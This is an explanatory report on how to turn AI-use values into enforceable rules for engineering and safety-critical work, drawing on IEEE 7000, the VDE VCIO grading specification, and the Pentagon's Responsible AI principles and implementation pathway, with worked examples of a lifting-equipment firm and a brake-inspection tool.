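# Enforceable, value-aligned guidelines for using AI in engineering and safety-critical work

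## What makes a rule about AI use enforceable

A guideline on AI use is a written statement of how people in an organisation should use AI. For example, a company may tell staff which chatbots can receive customer data, and a defence ministry may tell commanders how much testing an autonomous drone needs before launch. Most guidelines are advice, but some are binding rules, which people must follow because of a law, command, contract, licence, job or certificate. A binding rule is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach and act on it.

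Guidelines for AI in engineering cover two uses that are easily confused. In the first, an engineer uses AI as a tool to write control code, run a stress calculation or draft a test plan, and the finished product may contain no AI. In the second, AI is part of the product, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or selects targets for a weapon. The two uses need different checks. A colleague can redo a stress calculation and compare the answers before anything is built, but no one can test a vehicle's neural network on every scene it will meet on the road. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, a 2022 paper from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), warned that the techniques then available for verifying AI software gave less assurance than those for traditional software.

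Work or a system is safety-critical if its failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Engineers may have to show that the worst failures of a critical system have a probability below one in a billion per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this requires orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday work does, and that a team cannot reach it by applying everyday methods more diligently.

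Assurance is evidence, arranged into an argument, that a system or piece of work meets its requirements. Its fullest form is a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Specifying the application and environment is essential. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because the hazards lie where the software operates. For the same reason, an engineer can only show that a particular use of a general-purpose AI model is safe, since no such model is safe for engineering regardless of how it is used.

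### The six conditions

Having a policy does not show that employees follow it. Melbourne Business School, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that break company policy, 57% hid their use of it, and 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. A Deloitte survey of UK workers found a much lower rate, with almost one in ten having used a tool that their employer bans or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). The surveys asked different questions, and both depend on what people will admit, so neither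 gives a reliable rate of breaches.

An enforceable rule needs six things. This list combines ideas from auditing practice, the experience of workplace regulators, and legal writing on rules and standards, but it is not a published standard.

| Condition | Example: AI-written code for a train's braking controller |
|---|---|
| A named duty-holder | The software lead for the controller answers for the rule |
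| An observable duty | The lead runs the full test suite on each AI-written change before merging it |
| A record | The code repository stores the change, the test results and the lead's approval |
| A checker with authority | An assessor from outside the project audits the repository and can block a release |
| A consequence | An untested change comes out of the release, and the lead loses approval rights |
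| A controlled route for exceptions and revision | The chief engineer can waive a test in writing for one release, and reviews the rule twice a year |

The term "duty-holder" comes from safety law. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses it for the person or organisation that creates a risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. In a statute, the duty-holder is often a company. A rule inside the company has to be more specific and assign the duty to a post that one person fills.

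A duty is observable when two people given the same facts would agree on whether someone performed it. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use the example of driving on a motorway. The police can check a limit of 70 miles per hour mechanically, whereas "drive at a reasonable speed" requires a fresh judgement in every case. Software developers have had the same problem with written AI policies. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which proposes a structured format for these policies, warns that discussions among lawyers, managers and programmers easily produce policies that are too abstract to act on and that nobody can reliably test.

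Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of records in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. They imagine a firm that uses an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to email documents, and that claims "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that claim as worded. Their rewritten version names a policy and its version, covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March, lists the records needed to check the claim and who writes each one, and defines failure in advance. It matters who writes each record because the agent's own log can't reveal an email that was never entered in it. The auditor therefore compares that log with one from the server that issues approvals and one from the gateway through which all external mail must pass. In their constructed case, one email has a confirmation click in the agent's chat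 window but no matching approval on the server. This disproves the claim, provided the server's log is complete. If that log had been lost, the verdict on that email would have been "undecidable". *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI inside companies, lists what a record should contain: the policy's identifier and version, the attributes evaluated, the decision, its time, and any exception or approval.

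Economists have directly tested whether a checker makes a difference. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that were randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Injury rates fell 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, and injury costs fell 26%. The margins of error are wide (roughly 2% to 18% for the injury rate). The inspectors could also impose penalties, so the study does not separate the effect of inspection from the effect of possible penalties. It is still far better evidence than anything comparable on AI rules.

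New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens when compliance is poorly checked. The law covers hiring rather than engineering, but it is binding and auditors have examined its enforcement. Since July 2023 it has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year and information about the result is public. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits were published in the first six months. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the regulations also leave bias auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", and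 the law firm DLA Piper warned its clients about the finding in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller has since made a related complaint about the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that some risk assessments are voluntary and that the city relies on its agencies to declare which tools they use.

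Schuett and colleagues distinguish sanctions for past conduct, such as fines and liability, from measures such as licensing, which withhold permission before work begins until the applicant has satisfied the regulator. Withholding permission is more useful for safety-critical work because a fine is imposed only after the accident.

Exceptions to a rule need as much control as the rule itself. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025), a scheme for enforcing policies through software, allows only exceptions that are approved in advance, expire, and are logged. Without an approved way to depart from a rule, people with a good reason to do so will probably do it quietly, and the rule's owner won't learn that it needs changing.

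### Who can punish a breach

Six sources of binding force matter in engineering and defence.

| Source | Who can punish | Usual penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator or court | Fines, stop orders, prosecution |
| Military command | Superior officers and military courts | Reprimand, removal from post, court martial |
| Contract | The other party, through a court if need be | Termination, damages |
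| Professional licence | The licensing board | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Employment | The employer | Warning, loss of duties, dismissal |
| Product certification | The certifying authority | Refusal or withdrawal of the certificate |

One act can fall under rules from several sources. An engineer who approves an unchecked calculation may have to answer to both her employer and her licensing board, while the firm answers to its client under the contract. The source also affects how long a rule lasts. Amending a statute takes a legislature, but a department head can replace a memorandum in a day. The Pentagon issued its tenets for responsible AI in a memorandum.

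Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard meets most of the six conditions but is not binding. *The 10 guardrails*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, calls for an accountable owner, records that let third parties assess compliance, documented consequences for staff who act outside policy, and regular revision. It also states that the standard creates no new legal duties. (In October 2025 the department published a shorter successor with six practices.) A company can make the guardrails binding by writing them into its staff rules or supply contracts, because an employer or a customer can then act on a breach.

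The duties that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. Article 12 requires these systems to allow automatic logging. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to Zhao and colleagues, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as machinery.

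### Rewriting "humans remain accountable for AI outputs"

Many AI policies contain some version of this sentence, but nobody can break it because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. Suppose a firm that designs lifting equipment wants to apply it to strength calculations, some of which its engineers now produce with an AI assistant. There are systematic methods for deriving rules from values, but the six conditions are enough for this case.

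Start with the duty-holder:

> The checking engineer named on the job sheet is accountable for every strength calculation produced with AI.

Now there is someone to ask when a hoist fails. She still has no idea what she must do beforehand, so the next version replaces "is accountable" with an act:

> Before a strength calculation produced with AI leaves the firm, the checking engineer named on the job sheet recalculates the worst load case without AI and approves the calculation only if the two results agree within 5%.

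"Reviews carefully" would have been easier to write. But automation bias makes reading through a plausible answer a weak check, and a recalculation leaves something behind for others to inspect. The record comes next:

> Every strength calculation includes a statement, signed by its author, of whether AI helped produce it. The document system stores the recalculation, the checking engineer's login, the time, the AI tool and version, and a digital fingerprint of the approved file.

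The fingerprint changes if anyone edits the file, so the approval attaches to one exact document. The signed statement is there because an engineer who hides her use of AI would otherwise escape the rule altogether. Then the checker:

> Each month the quality manager picks ten calculations at random from the register of documents sent to clients and traces each to its record. The quality manager does not report to the head of design and may stop further documents from going to clients.

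Sampling from what left the building, instead of from the list of approvals, catches calculations that nobody approved. The consequence deals with the document and the person separately:

> The firm withdraws any calculation without a complete record. An engineer who approves one without recalculating loses approval rights until she has retrained. A second breach, or a false statement about AI use, goes to the disciplinary process.

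Last comes the route for exceptions and revision, which gives an urgent job a lawful way through and lets an auditor establish which text applied on a given day:

> Before the document leaves, the chief engineer may waive the recalculation in writing for one job and no more than 14 days. The chief engineer reviews this rule every six months and whenever the firm changes its AI tool. Each version has a number.

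The rule now meets all six conditions, and it is much narrower than the sentence it replaced. It covers only strength calculations, not who pays if a hoist drops its load. Zhao and colleagues concede a similar limit in their email case, where you cannot tell from even complete records what the approver understood. An engineer could copy the AI's figure into her own worksheet without any sign of a problem in the log. A fully enforceable rule can still have poor value alignment, meaning that following it does little to serve the value behind it. Value alignment in this sense is separate from training an AI model to behave as intended.

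### Precise rules or broad standards

Legal writers use "rule" more narrowly, to mean a command whose content is fixed in advance. They contrast it with a "standard", such as "take reasonable care", whose content a judge or regulator fills in afterwards. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice largely as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can cheaply work out what it requires. This favours precise rules for situations that recur often, such as AI-assisted calculations in a design office.

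The objection to specific rules is that AI changes too quickly for them. Schuett and colleagues, writing about regulating companies that develop the most advanced models, warn that such rules soon become outdated, cover some cases they shouldn't while missing others they should, and give firms little reason to invent better safeguards. Specific rules can also lead to box-ticking and sometimes gaming, for which the paper cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. The paper recommends that governments mostly begin with broad principles under close oversight and probably become more specific over time. The lifting-equipment rule is vulnerable to all these problems. Next year's AI tool may make mistakes that checking the worst load case would not catch, such as a wrong assumption about how people will use the hoist, and an engineer who has filled in the form may feel that she has done her duty.

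Aviation offers some support for the objection. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The problem has been in the requirements, which in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Checking compliance with an inadequate requirement therefore shows very little about safety.

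Broad wording alone doesn't answer the objection either. *AI Regulation*, a paper from BCS, the professional body for computing, records a meeting of British engineers at which Ibrahim Habli of the University of York argued that the field needs practice guidance from professional bodies, not more principles. A better answer is to keep the duty broad and be precise about the evidence required. British workplace law already does this. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, and HSE explains that it therefore applies to any technology, including AI. The law also requires a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety at work, and an inspector can ask to see it.

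Safety cases are more demanding because the operator has to argue explicitly that the system is acceptably safe and back each step with evidence. This duty covers even hazards that nobody foresaw when the law was written. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces safety cases to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

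For the lifting-equipment firm, this would mean that the checking engineer must confirm, without relying on the AI tool, that the equipment can carry its rated load. The record would have to show which hazards she considered, what method she used and what she found. The quality manager would then check that the record exists and judge whether the method suited the job. This is harder than only checking that the record exists, because the quality manager has to understand strength calculations and two competent managers may disagree. It can also become a paperwork exercise. *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (2026) criticises compliance documents compiled for periodic audits because they record claims without verifying evidence. To guard against this, the quality manager could redo some of the calculations and reject those that fail.

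## How a value is turned into a rule that can be checked

The rule for the lifting-equipment firm started from accountability, a value someone had already chosen, and relied on the writer's judgement at every step. Published methods also include choosing the values and recording each step from a value to a requirement.

Suppose a rail operator wants an AI tool to schedule brake inspections. The tool reads sensor data and fault histories and proposes a date for each train, which a planner accepts or changes. The managers say the tool must be safe and transparent. Those two words are too vague for a supplier to build to or an auditor to check against.

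### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. Its international designation is ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, according to WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the steps. Both authors worked on the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair.

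The work starts with a concept of operations, which describes what the system will do, for whom and in what setting. For the brake tool, it would list the depots involved and state that a planner can change any date. The organisation also has to commit time and money and involve a wide group of stakeholders. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the discussions, but the rest of the team stays responsible for the ethics of the design.

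The team and the stakeholders' representatives then answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory:

- Which human, social or economic values would the system help or harm if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to the character of the people affected in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of their own principles do team members see at stake and want to preserve in society? (duty ethics)

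A culture with its own ethical tradition can add a fourth question. For the brake tool, answers to the first question might include fewer delays but also missed defects. Answers to the second might include inspectors gradually losing the habit of judging wear for themselves. The lists of answers get long. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. Students who examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna found 54 ways its platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote.

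The team sorts the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and "value qualities", the specific ways that using the technology serves or undermines a core value. Stakeholders rarely describe a value completely. For example, someone worried about privacy may say only that a voice assistant's recordings must not be sold. The team therefore fills the gaps from law and philosophy.

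Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values using seven criteria. These include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation uses people merely as a means to an end, and whether its leaders can accept the priorities under their personal principles.

Each pair of core value and quality then becomes an "ethical value requirement". For privacy and informed consent, one requirement is that information given to users be "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". Where possible, the team adds a number that a tester can check. Some requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software. For example, a shop whose app has a help button must employ enough staff to respond to requests.

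Finally, the team looks for threats that could stop the system from meeting each requirement and writes a system requirement, called a control, against each threat. For high-risk systems it also estimates the likelihood and damage of each threat and documents the risk that remains. A Value Register numbers every link in the chain. An entry for the brake tool might look like this:

| Link | Entry |
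|---|---|
| Core value | 1. Safety |
| Value quality | 1.1 Inspectors find worn brakes in time |
| Ethical value requirement | 1.1.1 No inspection falls later than the brake manufacturer's maximum interval |
| Threat | 1.1.1.1 A sensor fails, and the tool treats missing data as a sign of healthy brakes |
| System requirement | 1.1.1.1.1 After 24 hours without data, the tool books the train into the next free inspection slot |

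An auditor who finds that the software lacks the last item can follow the numbers back to the value that item was meant to protect. She can also start from the values and look for any that never led to a requirement. After launch, the team records in the register whether each value turned out as planned, and an unexpected result can trigger a new round of analysis.

The evidence that this works in real projects is thin. Spiekermann and Winkler report that teams using the method detected ten times as many potential harms to values as teams using ordinary development approaches. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people, told them that the method would bring an "80–85% change" in how one designs a system and that he would use it again. The telemedicine company had already fixed its business purpose, and its management was reluctant to change it. *Value-based Engineering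 for Ethics by Design* (2020) presents that company as a proof of concept and one of four case studies. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), a later journal study of innovation planning, also comes from the method's developers. Finding more potential harms on paper is useful, but it doesn't show that the finished product harms fewer people. A better test would have two teams build the same product, one with the standard and one without, and compare the results in use.

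### Grading the system: VCIO and VDE SPEC 90012

A team that follows IEEE 7000 sets its own thresholds, so it can complete every step and still give itself easy requirements. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) warns that looking only at process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, therefore proposed grading the AI system as well as the process behind it. VDE's Hallensleben (2023) contrasts standardised descriptions like these grades with explicit ethical rules such as "100 severely injured better than 1 dead".

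The group's model, VCIO, has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates the value. Indicators, usually phrased as questions, show whether the system meets a criterion, and observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst.

Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. The group's example is a lake whose users all value water quality. People who drink from the lake want little phosphate in it, but people who fish there want more because it feeds the fish. Whoever decides what counts as a good phosphate reading therefore favors some users over others.

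In April 2022, VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022) wrote it with experts from several universities and from companies including BASF, Siemens and SAP. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Its grades run from A to G and are modelled on the energy labels on household appliances (VDE, 2022).

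To combine the grades, an assessor converts them to scores, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. She averages the scores of all indicators under a criterion, rounds the result and converts it back to a letter. She then averages the criteria in the same way to get a grade for the value. A G on a "negative anchor", which is a necessary condition, gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a "positive anchor", which is a sufficient condition, gives it an A. The assessor leaves out indicators that don't apply, and if a product contains several models or datasets, she grades an indicator by the worst of them.

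Averaging departs from the 2020 proposal, in which the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended minimum requirements for each grade. It reasoned that every indicator is necessary and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, checking a system for bias and then ignoring what you find is no better than not checking. The group admitted that suppliers would have little reason to exceed the required level on any single indicator, and suggested a "+" for those who do.

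### Transparency in the brake-inspection tool

In VDE SPEC 90012, one criterion for transparency is intelligibility, and one indicator for intelligibility is how far the system can be explained. Its observables, slightly shortened, are:

| Grade | Score | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | An interface gives details of the decision process, and people can follow the logic of the whole system |
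| B | 1 | An interface gives these details, and people can understand the reasons for a single decision |
| C | 2 | An interface shows the most relevant inputs and roughly how they interact |
| D | 3 | Only experts can use the explanations, and only afterwards |
| E | 4 | Experts first have to adapt the explanations to the particular model |
| F | 5 | People can understand the model only in theory |
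| G | 6 | There is no known way to interpret the model |

The planner has to judge the reasons for individual decisions, such as why the tool recommends inspecting train 14 three weeks late, so she needs at least a B. With a C, she would know which inputs matter in general, but perhaps not which ones mattered for train 14.

Averaging the four indicators for intelligibility can hide a failure. Suppose the supplier chose the most intelligible suitable model (A), designed the screen with feedback from users and others affected (A), and based its explanations for affected people on feedback from some of them (B). However, only the supplier's data scientists can explain a decision, and only afterwards (D). The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 3, which average to 1, so the tool gets a B for intelligibility even though the planner can't find out why it postponed an inspection. Making explainability a negative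 anchor wouldn't help under the specification's rules, because only a G triggers the anchor.

The specification leaves minimum levels to companies, users and governments, so the operator has to add its own. It also has to define a test, since two assessors could disagree about whether a planner "understands" a decision. One possible rule is:

> The operator uses the tool for brake inspections only while it is rated B or higher for explainability. Before a new version goes live, the fleet engineer picks 60 postponed inspections at random. For each, a planner names the sensor reading shown on the tool's screen as the main reason for postponement. The fleet engineer replaces that reading with one from a worn brake and runs the tool again. If the tool still postpones any of the 60 inspections, the new version does not go live.

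The sample size is 60 because, if 5% of all postponements would fail this test, the chance that 60 random ones all pass is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%. After 60 passes, the engineer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she would need 299 passes in a row. The operator has to choose the limit, since neither VCIO nor IEEE 7000 can supply it.

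### Whose values count and how to settle conflicts

Who takes part affects which values a team finds. Spiekermann and Winkler describe two groups of students who studied a system for tracking the location of older customers in a fashion shop. One group had read a standard list of values and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. The other group hadn't read the list but had visited the shop and talked to customers. It concluded that helpfulness mattered most. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as evidence that lists bias the search for values, but the shop visit may explain the difference instead.

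Asking people has limits too, since customers might willingly give up a protection that the law guarantees. IEEE 7000 partly addresses this by including existing ethical principles and guidelines in the ranking criteria, and Spiekermann and Winkler expect that legal and political commitments would move privacy back up the shop's list. Public bodies have less freedom to choose their values. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), written for US national security agencies, takes its values from the Constitution, statutes and ratified treaties. For the brake tool, the operator should consult planners, inspectors, drivers and passengers, but none of them can relax a legal limit.

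Safety and speed conflict whenever an inspection takes a train out of service. Ranking safety first doesn't settle how often to inspect, because taken literally it would keep every train in the depot. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggests favouring the value that keeps more options open later. An unnecessary inspection takes a train out of service for a day, while a brake failure may kill people. This supports a fixed limit, such as the manufacturer's maximum interval between inspections, that the operator may not exceed for any saving. Within that limit, the tool can weigh a small difference in expected wear against a cancelled service. A limit strict enough for the worst train in the fleet will still send healthy ones to the depot too early.

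Privacy can conflict with traceability. The specification gives its top grade for protecting human decisions from undue interference only if the system documents both its own proposal and the human's decision. For the brake tool, that log would show how often each planner overrules the machine, and a manager could use it to rank staff. The operator could replace names with codes and let only an accident investigator look up the names. But if the supplier also trains the tool on the log, the specification gives coded names only a D for data anonymity. Removing the codes would improve that grade, but an investigator could no longer tell who had approved a fatal postponement. The operator has to decide whether it needs privacy or traceability more, although it could avoid part of the conflict by keeping the log out of the training data.

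Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025) argue that the setting should determine which failures are disqualifying. They added a layer of ethical principles to VCIO and applied it to a robot that searches for radiological hazards. For the robot's protection against attacks, they propose treating a D as a failure, whereas the VDE specification would fail only a G. They also imagine that the robot detects most people 95% of the time but people of colour only 50% of the time. Since detection can be a matter of life and death, they suggest that this should lower the overall grade for justice. For an entertainment app that swaps faces less well for some skin tones, they consider it arguable that openly showing a low grade for non-discrimination is enough. Both cases are thought experiments and don't test whether assessors would make these judgements consistently.

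The AI Ethics Impact Group has a separate tool for setting the required level. It sorts applications into five classes by how much harm they could do and how far the people affected depend on the decision. Class 4 applications should not use an algorithmic system at all. Class 0 applications, such as purely industrial ones that don't significantly affect people's lives, need no ethical assessment. The brake tool wouldn't qualify for class 0, because passengers depend entirely on it being right.

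### Guidelines for different roles

Someone in the organisation then has to act on the requirements, and a designer needs different instructions from a product manager. Some companies, such as Rolls-Royce, write their own frameworks. *RAI Guidelines* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for producing guidelines that people in different roles can use. The researchers, at Nokia and Nokia Bell Labs, first compiled techniques from 17 papers on responsible AI into a draft catalogue. They revised the draft through interviews with 10 AI researchers and engineers and workshops with 4 standardisation experts, and compared it with ISO standards and the EU AI Act. The final catalogue has 22 guidelines.

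Each guideline states what to do but not how. For example, a team might have to evaluate a system across demographic groups using common fairness metrics, but can choose how to implement them. One guideline can therefore serve many projects, but it can't be enforced until someone adds a threshold, a record and a checker.

Fourteen AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company evaluated the catalogue through an interactive tool. In interviews, they said that the guidelines were usable across roles and grounded in regulation, and that the tool encouraged them to reflect on ethical questions early. These results are encouraging for a first trial, but they are the opinions of a small group and don't show whether anyone built a safer system or whether an auditor would have accepted the result. The comparison with the AI Act was made before the Act became law,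 so a company using the catalogue now should check it against the final text.

### Can principles or indicators guarantee anything?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles or values for AI. Many of them resembled the principles of medical ethics, and he argued that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks:

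- a common aim, the patient's health, with legal duties to put the patient first
- a long professional history with detailed norms of good conduct
- proven methods for translating principles into practice
- strong legal and professional accountability

He also thinks words such as "fairness" hide disagreement, because people can sincerely hold incompatible ideas of what fairness requires. The conflict emerges only when somebody has to write the requirement. Agreement on the principle does not resolve it, and each step of the translation needs its own justification. For example, everyone at the rail operator may favour transparency, but that gives them no reason to accept a B as the minimum or 60 as the sample.

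VCIO's developers largely accept this. They hold that every level involves new value judgements that stakeholders have to negotiate, but they reply that writing the levels down shows people exactly where they disagree. A passenger group that thinks a 5% failure rate is too high can challenge that number, which is easier than challenging a promise to be transparent. But the method can't make the operator listen, so Mittelstadt's point about accountability stands unless a regulator, customer or licensing board has power over the result.

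His comparison also fits some engineering work better than other work. He notes that software engineering has historically lacked licensing and a defined standard of care. Many engineers who design bridges or pressure vessels have both, and using an AI tool doesn't remove their duties. Safety is also a less disputed aim than fairness, although people can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing brake failures, for example.

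A different objection is that indicators come to replace the value they stand for. VDE SPEC 90012 gives some grounds for this worry. For the indicator on risks and harms, a supplier earns the best available grade by documenting all the risks well and giving the documents to customers. The size of the risks makes no difference. Similarly, the grade for security updates depends on how the supplier tells users about the period of support, so one month of updates can score as well as ten years if the information comes with the product. A supplier could improve both grades by hiring a technical writer. (Engineers face a related problem when they translate a written requirement into a formula that a computer can check.)

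The test for the brake tool has a similar weakness. A supplier could make the tool cancel any postponement as soon as one reading looks bad. The tool would then pass all 60 cases even if the reasons on the screen had nothing to do with the original decisions.

Auditors need indicators to check, so the practical answer is to choose ones closer to the value and change them when they stop working. Transparency matters in this case because it should help the planner catch mistakes. The operator could therefore slip some dangerous postponements into a training copy of the schedule each month and count how many the planners reject. If the planners keep approving these postponements, the explanations aren't helping them catch mistakes, whatever grade the tool has, and the fleet engineer should suspend its use for brakes until the supplier fixes the problem.

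## The Pentagon's Responsible AI principles and what auditors found

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has tried to turn its values into tasks on a far larger scale than one rail operator. It adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, added six "tenets" for carrying them out in May 2021, and published a plan with 64 "lines of effort", or tasks, in June 2022. Auditors have since checked how much of the plan DoD carried out.

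### From five principles to 64 tasks

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that consulted experts and the public for 15 months. They cover both combat and office work. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives them in full. In brief:

- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
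- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour.

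The first principle is the hardest to check because officers can disagree about what counts as "appropriate" judgement. The last is easier because a tester can try to switch a system off.

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the principles in a memorandum to senior leaders. The memo, which the Department of Defense (2021) addressed to commanders and agency directors among others, also set out the six tenets:

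- Governance: create structures for oversight and accountability, both for the whole department and within each component (the armed services, commands and defence agencies).
- Warfighter trust: train users, and build a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: develop tools and policies for managing risk from design through purchase to use.
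- Requirements validation: write responsible AI into the requirements that AI systems have to meet.
- Ecosystem: work with allies, industry and universities, and promote shared norms.
- Workforce: recruit, train and keep people who know how to do all this.

The principles mostly describe a good AI system and the people using it, while the tenets describe what an organisation needs in order to build one. For example, a drone can fail to be governable, but only an organisation can lack a trained workforce. An official who reports following the tenets is therefore telling you more about her office than about whether the system works.

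The memo also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the services, the Joint Staff, the inspector general's office and other parts of the department. It gave the council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish an implementation plan. The council finished in June 2022, about eight months late.

The result was the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (Department of Defense, 2022), which assigned each of its 64 lines of effort to one or more offices. Many went to the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads on AI across the department. Others went to the components or to the offices responsible for policy, purchasing, research and personnel.

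### Following "governable" down to the off switch

The pathway groups its tasks by tenet, so the work needed to make AI governable is spread over several of them. These are the most relevant lines:

| Line | Offices named | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.2 | CDAO, with the research and testing offices | Provide test tools that detect when an AI system degrades or comes under attack, and that can alert testers or operators to an attack |
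| 2.2.2 | Components' Responsible AI leads, vendors and developers | Require vendors and developers to give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| 2.2.3 | Programme offices and components | Issue guidance on who monitors a system after fielding, and on how operators report changes in performance or unexpected behaviour |
| 3.1.1 | CDAO, with the purchasing and research offices | Write standard contract clauses for independent government testing, performance monitoring, and immediate remedies when a system cannot be used in line with the principles |
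| 4.2.3 | Purchasing office, with CDAO and the testers | Tell programme offices how to write these requirements into contracts |

This is a sensible chain. It leads from a general wish to keep control of AI to clauses that a supplier would have to sign, which would let the government refuse a product that fails its tests.

But the chain stops short of a requirement for any particular system. Suppose a programme office is buying software that steers a small reconnaissance drone. Line 2.2.2 calls for a clear deactivation procedure, but does not specify how quickly it has to work or under what conditions. If an enemy jams the radio link, the operator can press the button as often as she likes and nothing will happen. The office would have to add something like this:

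> In each of 100 test flights, 50 with the radio link jammed, the drone returns control to the operator or lands by itself within five seconds of a stop command or loss of the link. The test agency records each flight, and the office does not accept the software if any flight fails.

The numbers are invented, and a real office would choose them to suit the drone's speed and the ground below. The pathway recognises the need for this work. Line 2.1.1 calls for guidance on turning the principles into "testable conjectures", and another group of lines is meant to help programmes write requirements that are testable and relevant to operations.

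Most of the 64 lines require an office to produce something, such as a toolkit, template, training course or report. Far fewer require a project to use it. The CDAO can complete line 2.1.2 by making good test tools widely available, even if no project runs them. Line 3.2.1 likewise requires only that blank "data cards" and "model cards" be provided. These standard forms support traceability by describing what data a model learned from and how it performs. Line 3.2.3 goes further by having the CDAO and the components' data officers use the forms to publish AI data in the department's catalogue.

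### Why the tenets bind weakly

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the 2026 audit, on the tenets' legal standing. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," she said, and not a department instruction. Instructions and directives are the department's standing rules, which assign duties until someone formally changes them. Czyz said the department has signalled that people should implement the tenets.

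The memo is still more than advice. It came from the department's second most senior official, and parts of it are direct orders, such as the one giving offices 14 days to name their representatives on the council. But the orders with deadlines all concern administrative arrangements. The memo sets no deadlines for the AI systems themselves, assigns no one to check them and sets no penalties.

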